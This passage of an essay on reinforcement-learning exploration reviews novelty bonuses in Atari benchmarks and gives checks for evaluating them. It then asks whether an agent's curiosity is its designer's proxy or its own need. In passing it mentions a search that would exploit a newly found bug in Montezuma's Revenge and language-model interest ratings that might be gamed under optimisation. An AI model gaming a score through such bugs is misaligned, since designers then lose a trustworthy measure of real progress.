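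The results were quite different in the other six games that Bellemare and colleagues had classed as hard to explore with rare rewards.

| Game, 200 million frames | ε-greedy | CTS | PixelCNN | RND | ICM | NoisyNets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 33.6 | 33.6 | 33.6 | 33.7 | 33.6 | 33.9 |
| Gravitar | 1,999 | 1,442 | 1,338 | 1,246 | 1,333 | 1,338 |
| Pitfall | −5.3 | −6.5 | −11.4 | −1.8 | −35.9 | −15.7 |
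| Private Eye | 26,039 | 5,277 | 12,211 | 19,422 | 26,364 | 4,340 |
| Solaris | 1,793 | 1,623 | 1,252 | 1,684 | 1,470 | 3,025 |
| Venture | 1,592 | 1,356 | 1,537 | 1,555 | 1,556 | 1,646 |

No bonus clearly beat ε-greedy in any of these games, and in Gravitar all four bonuses did worse. The Private Eye scores are unreliable, since the PixelCNN agent averaged 26,765 halfway through training and less than half of that at the end. In Venture, Rainbow scored more without a bonus than Ostrovski and colleagues' agent had with PixelCNN, which shows how much the learner matters.

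Across all 60 games, the bonuses lowered the final score more often than they raised it. The next table gives the number of games in which each agent finished with a higher score than ε-greedy, by any margin. The hard games are the 16 in the benchmark that Bellemare and colleagues classed as hard to explore, whether their rewards are rare or frequent.

| Exploration method | Hard games (16) | Other games (44) |
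|---|---|---|
| CTS | 3 | 15 |
| PixelCNN | 4 | 20 |
| ICM | 6 | 16 |
| RND | 7 | 18 |
| NoisyNets | 12 | 32 |

Some of the changes were very large. The CTS agent scored 27,028 in Seaquest, against 16,045 for ε-greedy. But it scored nothing in Elevator Action, where ε-greedy scored 75,946. In Chopper Command, RND scored almost four fifths less than ε-greedy.

Ali Taïga and colleagues compared whole learning curves and concluded that agents that do well in Montezuma's Revenge tend to do worse across the full set of games. In the final scores, this pattern comes mostly from NoisyNets, which did worse than any bonus in Montezuma's Revenge and much better elsewhere. Among the four bonuses, RND came first on both measures.

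### Retuning on other games

Across the full set of games, the bonuses still helped in only a few after retuning, so settings suited to Montezuma's Revenge were not the only reason they did badly elsewhere. Ali Taïga and colleagues retuned CTS and RND on five games that researchers had often used to tune ordinary agents: Pong, Asterix, Seaquest, Q*bert and Breakout. The best β for CTS fell from 0.0005 to 0.0001, and CTS's lead over ε-greedy in Seaquest, measured over the whole learning curve, grew from 120% to 140%. But neither bonus improved relative to ε-greedy in easy games outside the tuning set.

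The search for RND's β returned the original value, 0.00005. The experimenters didn't vary the learning rate this time, so the retuned agent had the same settings as the original. Tuning on Montezuma's Revenge doesn't seem to explain RND's weak results elsewhere, since tuning on five very different games led to the same β.

### Five times as much play

The 1.97 billion and 100 million frame counts come from the original RND and pseudo-count experiments, and Ali Taïga and colleagues did not rerun them. They extended their own runs from 200 million frames to one billion, on the seven hard games with rare rewards and on a set of mostly easy ones. The agents kept improving in the easy games, but in the hard games most scores levelled off and some fell.

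The abstract states that none of the methods benefited from more data in the hard games, but the paper later reports that RND did improve in Montezuma's Revenge. This exception matters because RND's record in that game raised the question about data in the first place. Part of the original agent's success may well be due to longer play.

They suspect that the bonus had run out in the agents that stalled. With ε at 0.01, such an agent takes few random actions, so it has little chance of finding anything new. They also accept that settings tuned for a billion frames would probably have given better results. The experiment therefore shows that these bonuses don't automatically benefit from more data, but it doesn't settle whether they could with better tuning.

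### Are bonuses meant only for hard games?

The gains from bonuses weren't concentrated in the hard games. CTS beat ε-greedy in about a fifth of the hard games and a third of the others, and RND beat it in a little over 40% of each. This weakens the defense that losses in easy games such as Pong don't matter because nobody needs a bonus there.

The reply still has some merit, because the list of hard games dates from 2016, when DQN with random actions made little progress in them. Rainbow now does well in Freeway and Venture without a bonus. For Rainbow, the clearest remaining cases of hard exploration in the rare-reward group are Montezuma's Revenge, where three bonuses multiplied the score by about six, and Pitfall, where nothing worked. Two games are too few to show how well bonuses work on hard problems in general. Evidence from outside Atari is more favorable. For example, E3B helped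 some agents in the invisible-path game.

Lintunen and Machado more recently found a similar trade-off with a different way of exploring. Their agent learns options, which are skills that last several steps, such as going down a ladder, and it learns how valuable each option is for earning points. A version that used options only to explore was competitive in the hardest games but did worse across all ten games. An exploration method can therefore be worth using in the hardest games and still be a poor default, which is a problem if the designer can't tell in advance how hard a game is.

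### Did the shared learner disadvantage some methods?

Testing every bonus on the same learner keeps the rest of the agent constant, but it can disadvantage methods that were designed as packages. In *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, an earlier version of the benchmark, Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019) acknowledge that they used RND's bonus without other techniques that had been critical to its original score. The 2021 experiments also left out the mixed Monte Carlo update, without which PixelCNN's bonus had made little difference in the hardest games. NoisyNets, by contrast, was part of Rainbow's original design, so Rainbow's settings may suit it particularly well.

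Rainbow may also already provide some of the benefit of a bonus. When an agent finds a rare reward by chance, its prediction for that step is badly wrong, so Rainbow replays the step often. The agent can then learn the route after finding the reward only a few times, whereas a weaker learner may need a bonus to make it return many times. Ali Taïga and colleagues suggest this explanation. If they are right, the benchmark shows that a good learner needs a bonus less often, but it doesn't show that the bonuses measure novelty badly.

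However, every bonus scored higher in Montezuma's Revenge than its original paper had reported for the same amount of play, so the learner is unlikely to have seriously handicapped them.

Mhammedi and Cohan (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization*, give the best evidence that a learning agent can fail to get the full benefit of a novelty signal. Their method, GowU, uses RND's prediction error but trains no policy while it explores. It runs many copies of the game at once. In each copy, it repeats one randomly chosen action, with occasional deviations, for at most 20 steps. It then selects the surviving copy with the highest score, breaking ties by largest RND error. Copies in which the character has died restart from the selected copy's state.

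In Montezuma's Revenge, the routes found this way averaged 98,249 points after 400 million frames, whereas the original RND agent scored 8,152. Exploration failed when the experimenters removed the RND error from the choice of the winning copy, so the novelty signal was essential even though no agent received it as a reward. The gap in scores doesn't measure the effect of the learner alone, because GowU, unlike the RND agent, can restore saved states.

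### Montezuma's Revenge in 2025 and 2026

GowU also needs a second phase, which trains a policy on the best routes and takes far more play than the exploration does. The table compares the finished agents with the scores that Mhammedi and Cohan collected from earlier papers. MEME and BYOL-Hindsight are later agents with novelty bonuses. BYOL-Hindsight's scores are approximate readings from a graph.

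| Method | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall | Venture |
|---|---|---|---|
| RND | 8,152 | −3 | 1,859 |
| MEME | 9,429 | 7,821 | 2,583 |
| BYOL-Hindsight | 14,517 | 16,211 | 2,328 |
| Go-Explore, shrunken frames | 43,791 | 6,945 | 2,281 |
| GowU | 196,312 | 101,972 | 6,436 |

The two highest scores in Montezuma's Revenge come from Go-Explore and GowU, which restore saved states and then train on the routes they found. Go-Explore scored far higher, at 1.7 million points, but it used hand-picked features, which GowU doesn't use.

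A very high score also needs checking because it may come from exploiting a bug in the game. Mhammedi and Cohan had to treat one situation in Montezuma's Revenge as a death because the search would otherwise have exploited a newly discovered bug.

Several recent papers use Montezuma's Revenge as one test among many. Lintunen and Machado include it in a set of ten difficult games, all played with the same settings. Their agent beat the three agents it was compared with in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, but none of the four scored above zero in Pitfall.

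*TopoExplore* (Carlson, 2026) adds one term to Go-Explore's rule for choosing cells. The term favors cells on the edge of a region that the agent has walked around but never entered. Carlson tuned the method on one set of artificial worlds and tested it on 189 others. It found the goal in 167 of them, while plain Go-Explore found it in 152. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent entered a surrounded room sooner in five out of six comparisons, but such rooms are rare there and the score didn't change. Scores in Montezuma's Revenge can therefore fail to show a real improvement, as well as exaggerate one.

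Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, use the game as a final test of learning progress monitoring. Their method trains one network to predict the next observation and a second to estimate how large the first network's error was before its latest update. The bonus is

(expected error before the update) − (error now)

The agent earns a bonus where its predictions are improving. Random static on a television is always surprising but never becomes more predictable, so the agent soon earns no bonus for watching it.

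In Montezuma's Revenge, this agent earned a meaningful score within 20 million steps. RND needed 50 million according to the paper's text, and more than 40 million according to a caption. NGU earned nothing in 50 million steps, but Hou and colleagues had to rebuild it, and Carlson puts the budget of NGU and its successor at tens of billions of frames. The result shows that the agent started scoring early in one game, but not how far it would eventually get.

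The label "hard exploration game" is also used more loosely now. Hou and colleagues apply it to Space Invaders, although the 2016 list classes that game as easy and Rainbow scored higher on it with ε-greedy than with RND.

### Five checks for a new bonus

A designer can find most of the faults described so far with five checks.

1. Compare the bonus with true counts in a small world. In a maze with a few hundred states, the program can keep an exact table and plot each state's bonus against 1/√N. If a state earns little on the first visit, the hash code or density model mistakes new states for familiar ones. If states with one visit and 25 visits earn the same, as they did with PixelCNN in Lobel and colleagues' grid, the method isn't counting properly. If the bonus falls equally everywhere, it probably follows a fixed schedule.

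2. Change the representation and keep the rest. The designer can mask a clock, add the key to the state or compute the hash code from different features. A large change in the results shows that success depends on what the designer chose to count, as with Go-Explore's two kinds of cell. Adding noise to the observation shows whether the bonus rewards randomness. Hou and colleagues did this in a simple driving task by adding an action that replaces the observation with random numbers. The share of states that ICM visited fell from 91% to 13%, while their own method's share fell from 77% to 67%.

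3. Plot visits and the remaining bonus over time, separately for each room. If the bonus stays high everywhere, the representation is probably too fine. If it disappears while most rooms are unseen, the representation is probably too coarse. If the agent stops visiting a room that borders on unexplored ones, it may have detached, and if it keeps setting out for that room but seldom arrives, it may be derailing. Lintunen and Machado chart which rooms appear in the agent's stored experience at each stage of training, so an abandoned room shows up as a gap. A total over all rooms can still be informative. In Hou and colleagues' run, the bonus faded and then jumped at about 20 million steps, when the agent entered a new region.

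4. Remove the bonus and train again with the same learner, the same amount of play and equally careful tuning. If the score stays the same, the learner was doing the work, as Rainbow was in Venture. If the score rises, the bonus was distracting the agent. Training a finished agent for a while without the bonus is a separate test, which shows how much of its movement served only to collect the bonus.

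5. Test on games that played no part in tuning. If the gain disappears, the settings were fitted to the tuning game. Modified versions of that game are a cheap first step. *JAXtari* (2026), an Atari test suite built for easy modification, has variants of Montezuma's Revenge in which the snakes move, the spiders jump, the dark rooms are lit or the enemies are gone. The listed changes don't rearrange the rooms, though, so a bonus that passes this test still has to prove itself in other games.

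## Whether the failures show that the novelty signal belongs to the designer

When one of these checks exposes a fault, the designer usually repairs it by changing the state representation or the formula for the bonus. That suggests a general argument about what the agent's curiosity amounts to:

1. What the agent treats as new depends on a state representation and a formula.
2. A person chose both so that the agent would do well at a task.
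3. If a person decides what a drive aims at in order to serve a task, the drive is that person's proxy and not a need of the agent's own.
4. So the agent's "curiosity" is its designer's proxy and not a need of its own.

A proxy here is a stand-in for what the designer wants. The designer wants the agent to find the key but can't reward progress towards it, so they reward rarely visited states instead. The argument's first two steps are about where the bonus comes from, and its conclusion is about whose it is. The argument needs the third step to connect them, and most of the disagreement is about that step.

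Researchers call the bonus an intrinsic reward, but that name doesn't settle whose reward it is. *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2022) repeats a definition by which a motivation is intrinsic if it comes from comparing pieces of information, regardless of what they mean. A count of raw frames fits this definition. Hunger is one of the clearest examples of a need of one's own, but the paper classes it as internal and extrinsic. A bonus can therefore be intrinsic in this sense without being a need at all.

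### Which failures are evidence

The failures of representation support the claim that novelty depends on a representation. A clock on the screen made every MiniHack observation new. When Tang and colleagues added the enemies' positions to the hash code, the agent neglected other rooms. In both cases, what counted as new changed while the game's rules stayed the same. The alarm environment shows that a bonus can also favor the less informative choice, so it is at best an imperfect stand-in for what people want from exploration.

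Successes are equally good evidence that the novelty signal belongs to the designer. Go-Explore did far better with hand-picked cells than with shrunken frames. Ecoffet and colleagues explain that domain knowledge helps because the designer can build cells from only the "features relevant for exploration", which means someone had to know which features those were. A bonus that worked perfectly would depend on its representation as much as a faulty one, but the dependence would be harder to notice.

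When tuning, researchers kept the settings that worked best, which supports the claim that a person made these choices to serve a task. Experts have often done a good deal of work before the agent trains, though Aubret and colleagues write that intrinsic motivation requires no additional expert supervision. Their statement may be true of the training itself.

Detachment and derailment mostly don't bear on whether the novelty signal belongs to the designer. In detachment the agent forgets the frontier, and in derailment it fails to get back to it. Both can happen when every count is correct. Go-Explore's archive and separate return step deal with them without changing how novelty is defined.

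A failure of memory also wouldn't show that a drive isn't the agent's own. A squirrel that forgets where it buried its nuts still feels its own hunger. The exceptions are cases where the representation causes the loss, as when an archive discards the only state with the key because its cells don't record the key.

### Why no representation is neutral

A designer can't avoid the choice by treating every difference between observations as equally important, because that makes any two distinguishable things exactly as similar as any other two. The physicist Satosi Watanabe proved this in the 1960s. His result is called the ugly duckling theorem, because by this measure a duckling resembles a swan as much as one swan resembles another.

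Two questions about the maze are enough to illustrate the proof: is the agent at the door, and does it hold the key? The answers distinguish four situations. One could also ask other questions, such as whether at least one of these is true. In the proof, a question is the list of situations in which its answer is yes. Four situations allow 2⁴ = 16 such lists, including the full list (always yes) and the empty list (always no).

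A question has the answer yes for two given situations only if both are on its list. Each of the other two situations may be on the list or not, which gives 2² = 4 such questions. By the same reasoning, four questions have the answer no for both, so any two situations have the same answer on 8 of the 16 questions.

Which questions seem contrived depends on which ones we start from. If we start from the door and key questions, as people normally would, most of the others may seem contrived. One of these is the match question, which is whether the door and key questions have the same answer. But if we started from the key and match questions, the door question would be the contrived one, since the agent is at the door exactly when the key and match questions have the same answer. The table compares each situation to the one where the agent is at the door and has the key.

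| Situation | Agreement on door and key | Agreement on key and match | Agreement on all 16 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the door, no key | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 8 of 16 |
| Away from the door, with key | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 8 of 16 |
| Away from the door, no key | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 8 of 16 |

The most different situation depends on which two questions come first. When all the questions are taken together, no situation is the most different.

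The philosopher Nelson Goodman reached the same result in *Seven Strictures on Similarity* by counting the classes that objects share. In a universe of three objects, any two belong together to exactly two classes, the pair and the trio. In a universe of n objects, any two share 2ⁿ⁻² classes. Goodman considers counting only the important properties, but answers that importance, and therefore similarity, varies with the context and with people's interests. At an airport, a passer-by may compare suitcases by shape and color, the pilot by weight, and the owner by destination.

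This means that a count-based bonus can generalise only if some differences between frames matter more than others. If every difference matters equally, a visit to one frame gives no more reason to raise the count of a second frame than of a third. A hash code or the metric induced by a density model gives some differences more weight, whereas a table of exact frames does not and so treats nearly every frame as new.

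The theorem doesn't imply that all preferences are equally good. In Montezuma's Revenge the key opens doors, so a representation that leaves it out is a poor one for getting through them. A rule based only on the game's dynamics, which groups states that lead to the same future whatever the agent does, would separate far too many states, because the skull's exact position also affects the future for a few steps. Somebody still has to decide, before the agent has discovered the game's rules, how much each difference matters.

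### Animals have a standpoint too

If similarity always depends on a standpoint, it does for animals too. An animal doesn't choose its senses or nervous system, which treat some situations as the same and others as different. So depending on a representation doesn't by itself distinguish machines from animals.

Unlike an animal, the machine has a human designer, but animals' rewards also have a history. *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, by Singh, Lewis and Barto, points out that reinforcement learning is modelled partly on reward in animals but doesn't specify where the rewards come from. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2010), Singh, Lewis and colleagues propose evolution as the source, treating it as a pressure towards reward functions that lead to evolutionary success across many environments.

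Under this account, as Aubret and colleagues summarise it, curiosity gives an animal no immediate advantage but leads it to acquire skills that help it later. A young animal that enjoys prying things open gains no food from it while its parents still feed it, but may later be better at opening nuts. Similarly, a count-based bonus does not add to the score in Montezuma's Revenge, but it can lead an agent to learn behaviour that does.

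Barto, Singh and Lewis, in *Intrinsically Motivated Machines*, conclude that no hard and fast features separate intrinsic from extrinsic reward signals, and they propose a continuum instead. Eating serves evolutionary success fairly directly and play serves it indirectly, but both are rewarding because they contributed to it.

If a drive isn't one's own because it exists to serve something else, then no animal has a curiosity of its own either, which is a serious problem for the argument. A defender can answer that evolution isn't a person and has no aims, so an animal's drives can't be anyone's proxy. That is correct, but it doesn't yet explain why a drive should belong to its bearer only if nobody planned it.

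### People who explored for nothing

People, like count-based agents, can waste time on novelty that leads nowhere. *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments* (Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 63 participants clicked through a network of 61 pictures by choosing one of three disks below each picture. Three of the pictures were goals, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs, and participants had to reach a goal five times.

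A chain of six pictures led to the goals, and one disk in each picture led to a trap. At the fourth picture, another disk led to a side area of 50 pictures with no goal. There, two of the three disks led to another picture in the area at random, and the third led back to the chain.

Participants knew there were three goals, but the experimenters had arranged the final step so that each person almost always reached the same one. For some, it was the goal worth 4 francs, and these people had nothing to gain from exploring after their first success.

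Participants whose goal was worth only 2 francs spent the most time in the side area, and their searches were about as long in the last round as in the second. They had a reason to look for something better, but not to keep looking where everything was random. Some participants who had already found the 4-franc goal also kept entering the side area. The published figures may understate this, because the researchers excluded four participants who had taken more than three times as many actions as their group's average, and three of those were in the 4-franc group.

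Poor memory for the route doesn't seem to be the explanation. When participants drew the connections between the pictures afterwards, 30 of the 57 included in the analysis reproduced the whole path from the traps to the last picture before the goals.

Modirshanechi and colleagues then fitted four learning models to the choices. One rewarded novelty, meaning pictures that had seldom appeared. Another rewarded surprise, a third rewarded information about how the pictures were connected, and the fourth had no intrinsic reward. The novelty model described most participants best. It correctly predicted over 40% of individual choices in the first round and over 60% in the last, compared with 33% for guessing.

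Under the bonus formula from the maze example, the side area stays attractive to such a model because each of its 50 pictures appears rarely. After 100 random jumps, each has appeared about twice and still earns 0.035, while a picture on the main route that has appeared 100 times earns 0.005. The side area loses its appeal sooner for a model that seeks information, because once the model has learned that the jumps are random, it has nothing more to learn about them.

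The model has about 30 adjustable parameters, and Modirshanechi and colleagues present it as a summary of the data, without claiming that people's minds work this way. It also treats each picture as one state, so it can't show what people count as the same. *Novelty is not surprise* describes an earlier experiment without random jumps, in which novelty also explained people's exploration better than surprise or uncertainty did.

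Nobody designed these people's interest in unfamiliar pictures for the task, but it led them astray much as a count would. A drive can therefore fail like this without being a designer's proxy. A defender of the argument can reasonably reply that the detour was a waste by the experimenters' standard, which was money. The participants may have enjoyed the pictures or wanted to know what else was there, in which case the time wasn't wasted for them. With an Atari agent, it is hard to see what standard there could be other than the designer's.

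### What a sheepdog has and an Atari agent lacks

That reply points to a better version of the argument. The current version is too quick to conclude that a drive is borrowed because a person chose it. Shepherds have bred dogs for generations to notice and circle moving animals, because this serves a task. Few people would conclude that the urge to circle sheep belongs to the shepherd and not to the dog. If the urge is the dog's own, a drive can be one's own even though somebody else chose it for a purpose, and a defender of the argument has to say what the dog has that the Atari agent lacks.

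One answer is that the dog has needs. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that things are relevant to people because people have bodies, needs and a situation to deal with, whereas a programmer has to supply a computer's standards of relevance. An example from Goodman fits this well, although he uses it for another purpose. One glass holds water, a second holds hydrochloric acid, and a third holds water colored bright red with vegetable dye. The first two look alike because both liquids are colorless, but a thirsty person would group the first with the third, and the standard for that grouping comes from the person's own thirst.

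Froese and Ziemke (2009), in *Enactive artificial intelligence*, make a similar criticism of robots. They argue that giving a program a body isn't enough for genuine agency if a designer still defines from outside what it values. They take living things as their model because a living thing has to maintain itself and can fail to, so some things are good or bad for it whatever anyone else wants.

An Atari agent has nothing comparable at stake. When the character in Montezuma's Revenge touches the skull, the agent loses only what the reward settings specify. Bellemare and colleagues could decide whether a lost life ended the episode, and the program kept running either way, whereas a shepherd can't decide whether starvation is bad for the dog.

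This version explains why the dog's drive is its own and the agent's isn't, and it is the strongest case for the conclusion. But it no longer relies on the failures. The test is now whether the system has needs, so a program without any would fail even if its bonus worked perfectly, while a hungry animal would pass however often novelty distracted it. The defender still has to explain why the evolutionary history behind an animal's need for food doesn't count as an outside source when a designer's decision does. The most likely explanation is that going without food has consequences for the animal that don't depend on any reward signal, since an animal that felt no hunger would still starve.

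### Does learning the representation change the verdict?

When a network learns the representation, nobody directly decides which observations count as the same. That weakens the second step of the argument, but the designer still chooses what the network is trained to do. Tang and colleagues trained their network to reconstruct the screen, and Henaff and colleagues trained the one in E3B to identify the agent's last action.

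The difference is partly one of degree. With SmartHash, someone listed the facts that mattered. Nobody does this with E3B, so its designer controls only loosely what counts as new and may be surprised by the result. Even then, the agent may still have nothing at stake. If a drive is an agent's own because of the agent's needs, learning the representation doesn't make the novelty signal the agent's own.

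### Letting a language model judge

More recently, Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023), in *OMNI*, proposed using a language model instead of a count to judge what is interesting. They argue that formulas for novelty and diversity often lead to pathological results when an algorithm optimises them, and they cite pseudo-counts and Go-Explore among the attempts at such formulas. They chose a language model because it has learned from a vast amount of text in which people write about what they find interesting or boring.

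OMNI chooses which tasks an agent practices. It first favors tasks on which the agent's success rate is changing, a sign that the agent is learning or forgetting something. A language model then labels each task as interesting or boring, and OMNI multiplies a boring task's chance of selection by 0.001.

The first test used Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. It included 15 interesting tasks, 90 boring ones (such as collecting several pieces of wood instead of one), and 1,023 that the agent could never complete. If the agent were improving equally at all 105 learnable tasks, boring ones would take up 86% of its practice without the language model and 0.6% with it. The table shows how many tasks the agent learned in the median run.

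| How the program chose tasks | Interesting tasks learned, of 15 | All tasks learned, of 105 |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 3 | 4 |
| By learning progress | 9 | 55 |
| By learning progress and the language model | 14 | 82 |

The agent also learned more of the boring tasks despite practising them less, presumably because the skills overlap. The language model did almost as well as an ideal judge built for comparison.

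Zhang and colleagues still made several of the choices themselves. They decided which 15 tasks were interesting, wrote the instruction to seek "interestingly different skills", and gave the language model examples of good choices. They also removed the enemies and the search for food from the game, and dropped survival tasks such as sleeping. Those tasks came closest to mattering because of the agent's own needs, and Zhang and colleagues removed them before the language model judged anything.

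*Intelligent Go-Explore* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2024) uses a language model inside Go-Explore to choose which archived state to return to, which actions to try there, and which new states to add to the archive. The program still returns by restoring saved states. The table gives success rates with GPT-4 on three tasks: an arithmetic puzzle, placing one object next to another in a grid world, and a text-based cooking game.

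| Version | Arithmetic | Grid world | Cooking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model makes all three choices | 100% | 84% | 92% |
| Archive keeps every new state | 93% | 64% | 64% |
| Random choice of state to return to | 96% | 48% | 76% |
| Random actions | 68% | 24% | 0% |
| Go-Explore with visit counts | 38% | 4% | 0% |

The version that used visit counts did much worse than the one that used a language model, but it also chose its actions at random. Replacing only the language model's choice of actions with random ones hurt performance more in every task than removing its judgement of what was new. Much of the language model's advantage therefore comes from choosing better actions. Its judgement of novelty probably helps too, but with 25 runs each in the grid world and the cooking game, the size of that effect is uncertain.

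Lu and colleagues hope the language model will recognise valuable discoveries that no user anticipated. If it does, no person has chosen in advance everything that counts as new, and the second step of the argument is no longer strictly true. But they also describe the models as "proxies of human judgment". They tell the model in the prompt that a state is interestingly new if it is relevant to the task or could lead to further discoveries, so they have tied novelty to the task in words, as earlier designers did with a grid size. The rest of the choice is now spread among the people who wrote the training text, the company that trained the model, and whoever described the game to it, so although the signal is still a proxy, it makes less sense to attribute it to one designer.

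*OMNI-EPIC* (2024), a successor to OMNI, still needs a similarity measure. It uses a language model to invent tasks and then to judge whether each is interesting. Because the archive of earlier tasks can become too long for the model to process at once, the program first selects a fixed number of the tasks most similar to the new one, and the model compares the new task with those. If the similarity measure selects the wrong tasks, an old idea can pass for a new one.

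Zhang and colleagues think a language model used to judge which tasks are interesting could have the same problems as a formula. If training rewarded a program for inventing tasks that the model rates as interesting, they think those ratings might eventually stop being a good guide. They suggest continuing to correct the model with people's feedback, which would again give people the final say on what is interesting.

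### What would count against the argument

The clearest counterexample would be an agent whose representation developed from what it had to do to keep running. One such agent would be a robot that shuts down permanently if it doesn't find enough energy. Nobody tells it which differences between situations matter. It changes how it groups situations as it learns to stay charged, and it treats any situation those groups don't yet cover as new.

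An experimenter could test such a robot by changing its needs. Suppose a hardware change makes it charge from heat instead of light. If it then began to notice unfamiliar warm places and stopped distinguishing between shades of light, without anyone editing the representation or the bonus, its needs would be determining what counts as novel, as the designer's choices do in count-based methods. The case would be stronger if the robot continued to explore in ways that kept it running even when this lowered its score on the designer's task.

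A simulated version would need more care, because "energy" in a program may be just another number that lowers the reward, which would make it one more of the designer's settings. To avoid this, the energy would have to limit what the agent can go on doing, whatever the reward function contained. Using a computer to search for good reward functions, as Singh and colleagues describe evolution doing, raises the same problem, because someone has to write the measure of success.

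A representation that worked almost everywhere without adjustment would be weaker counterevidence, because it would suggest that the distinctions come from the environments more than from anyone's task. Go-Explore's automatic tuning partly achieves this, but its designers still had to set the target number of cells, and hand-picked features still led to higher scores in Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall.
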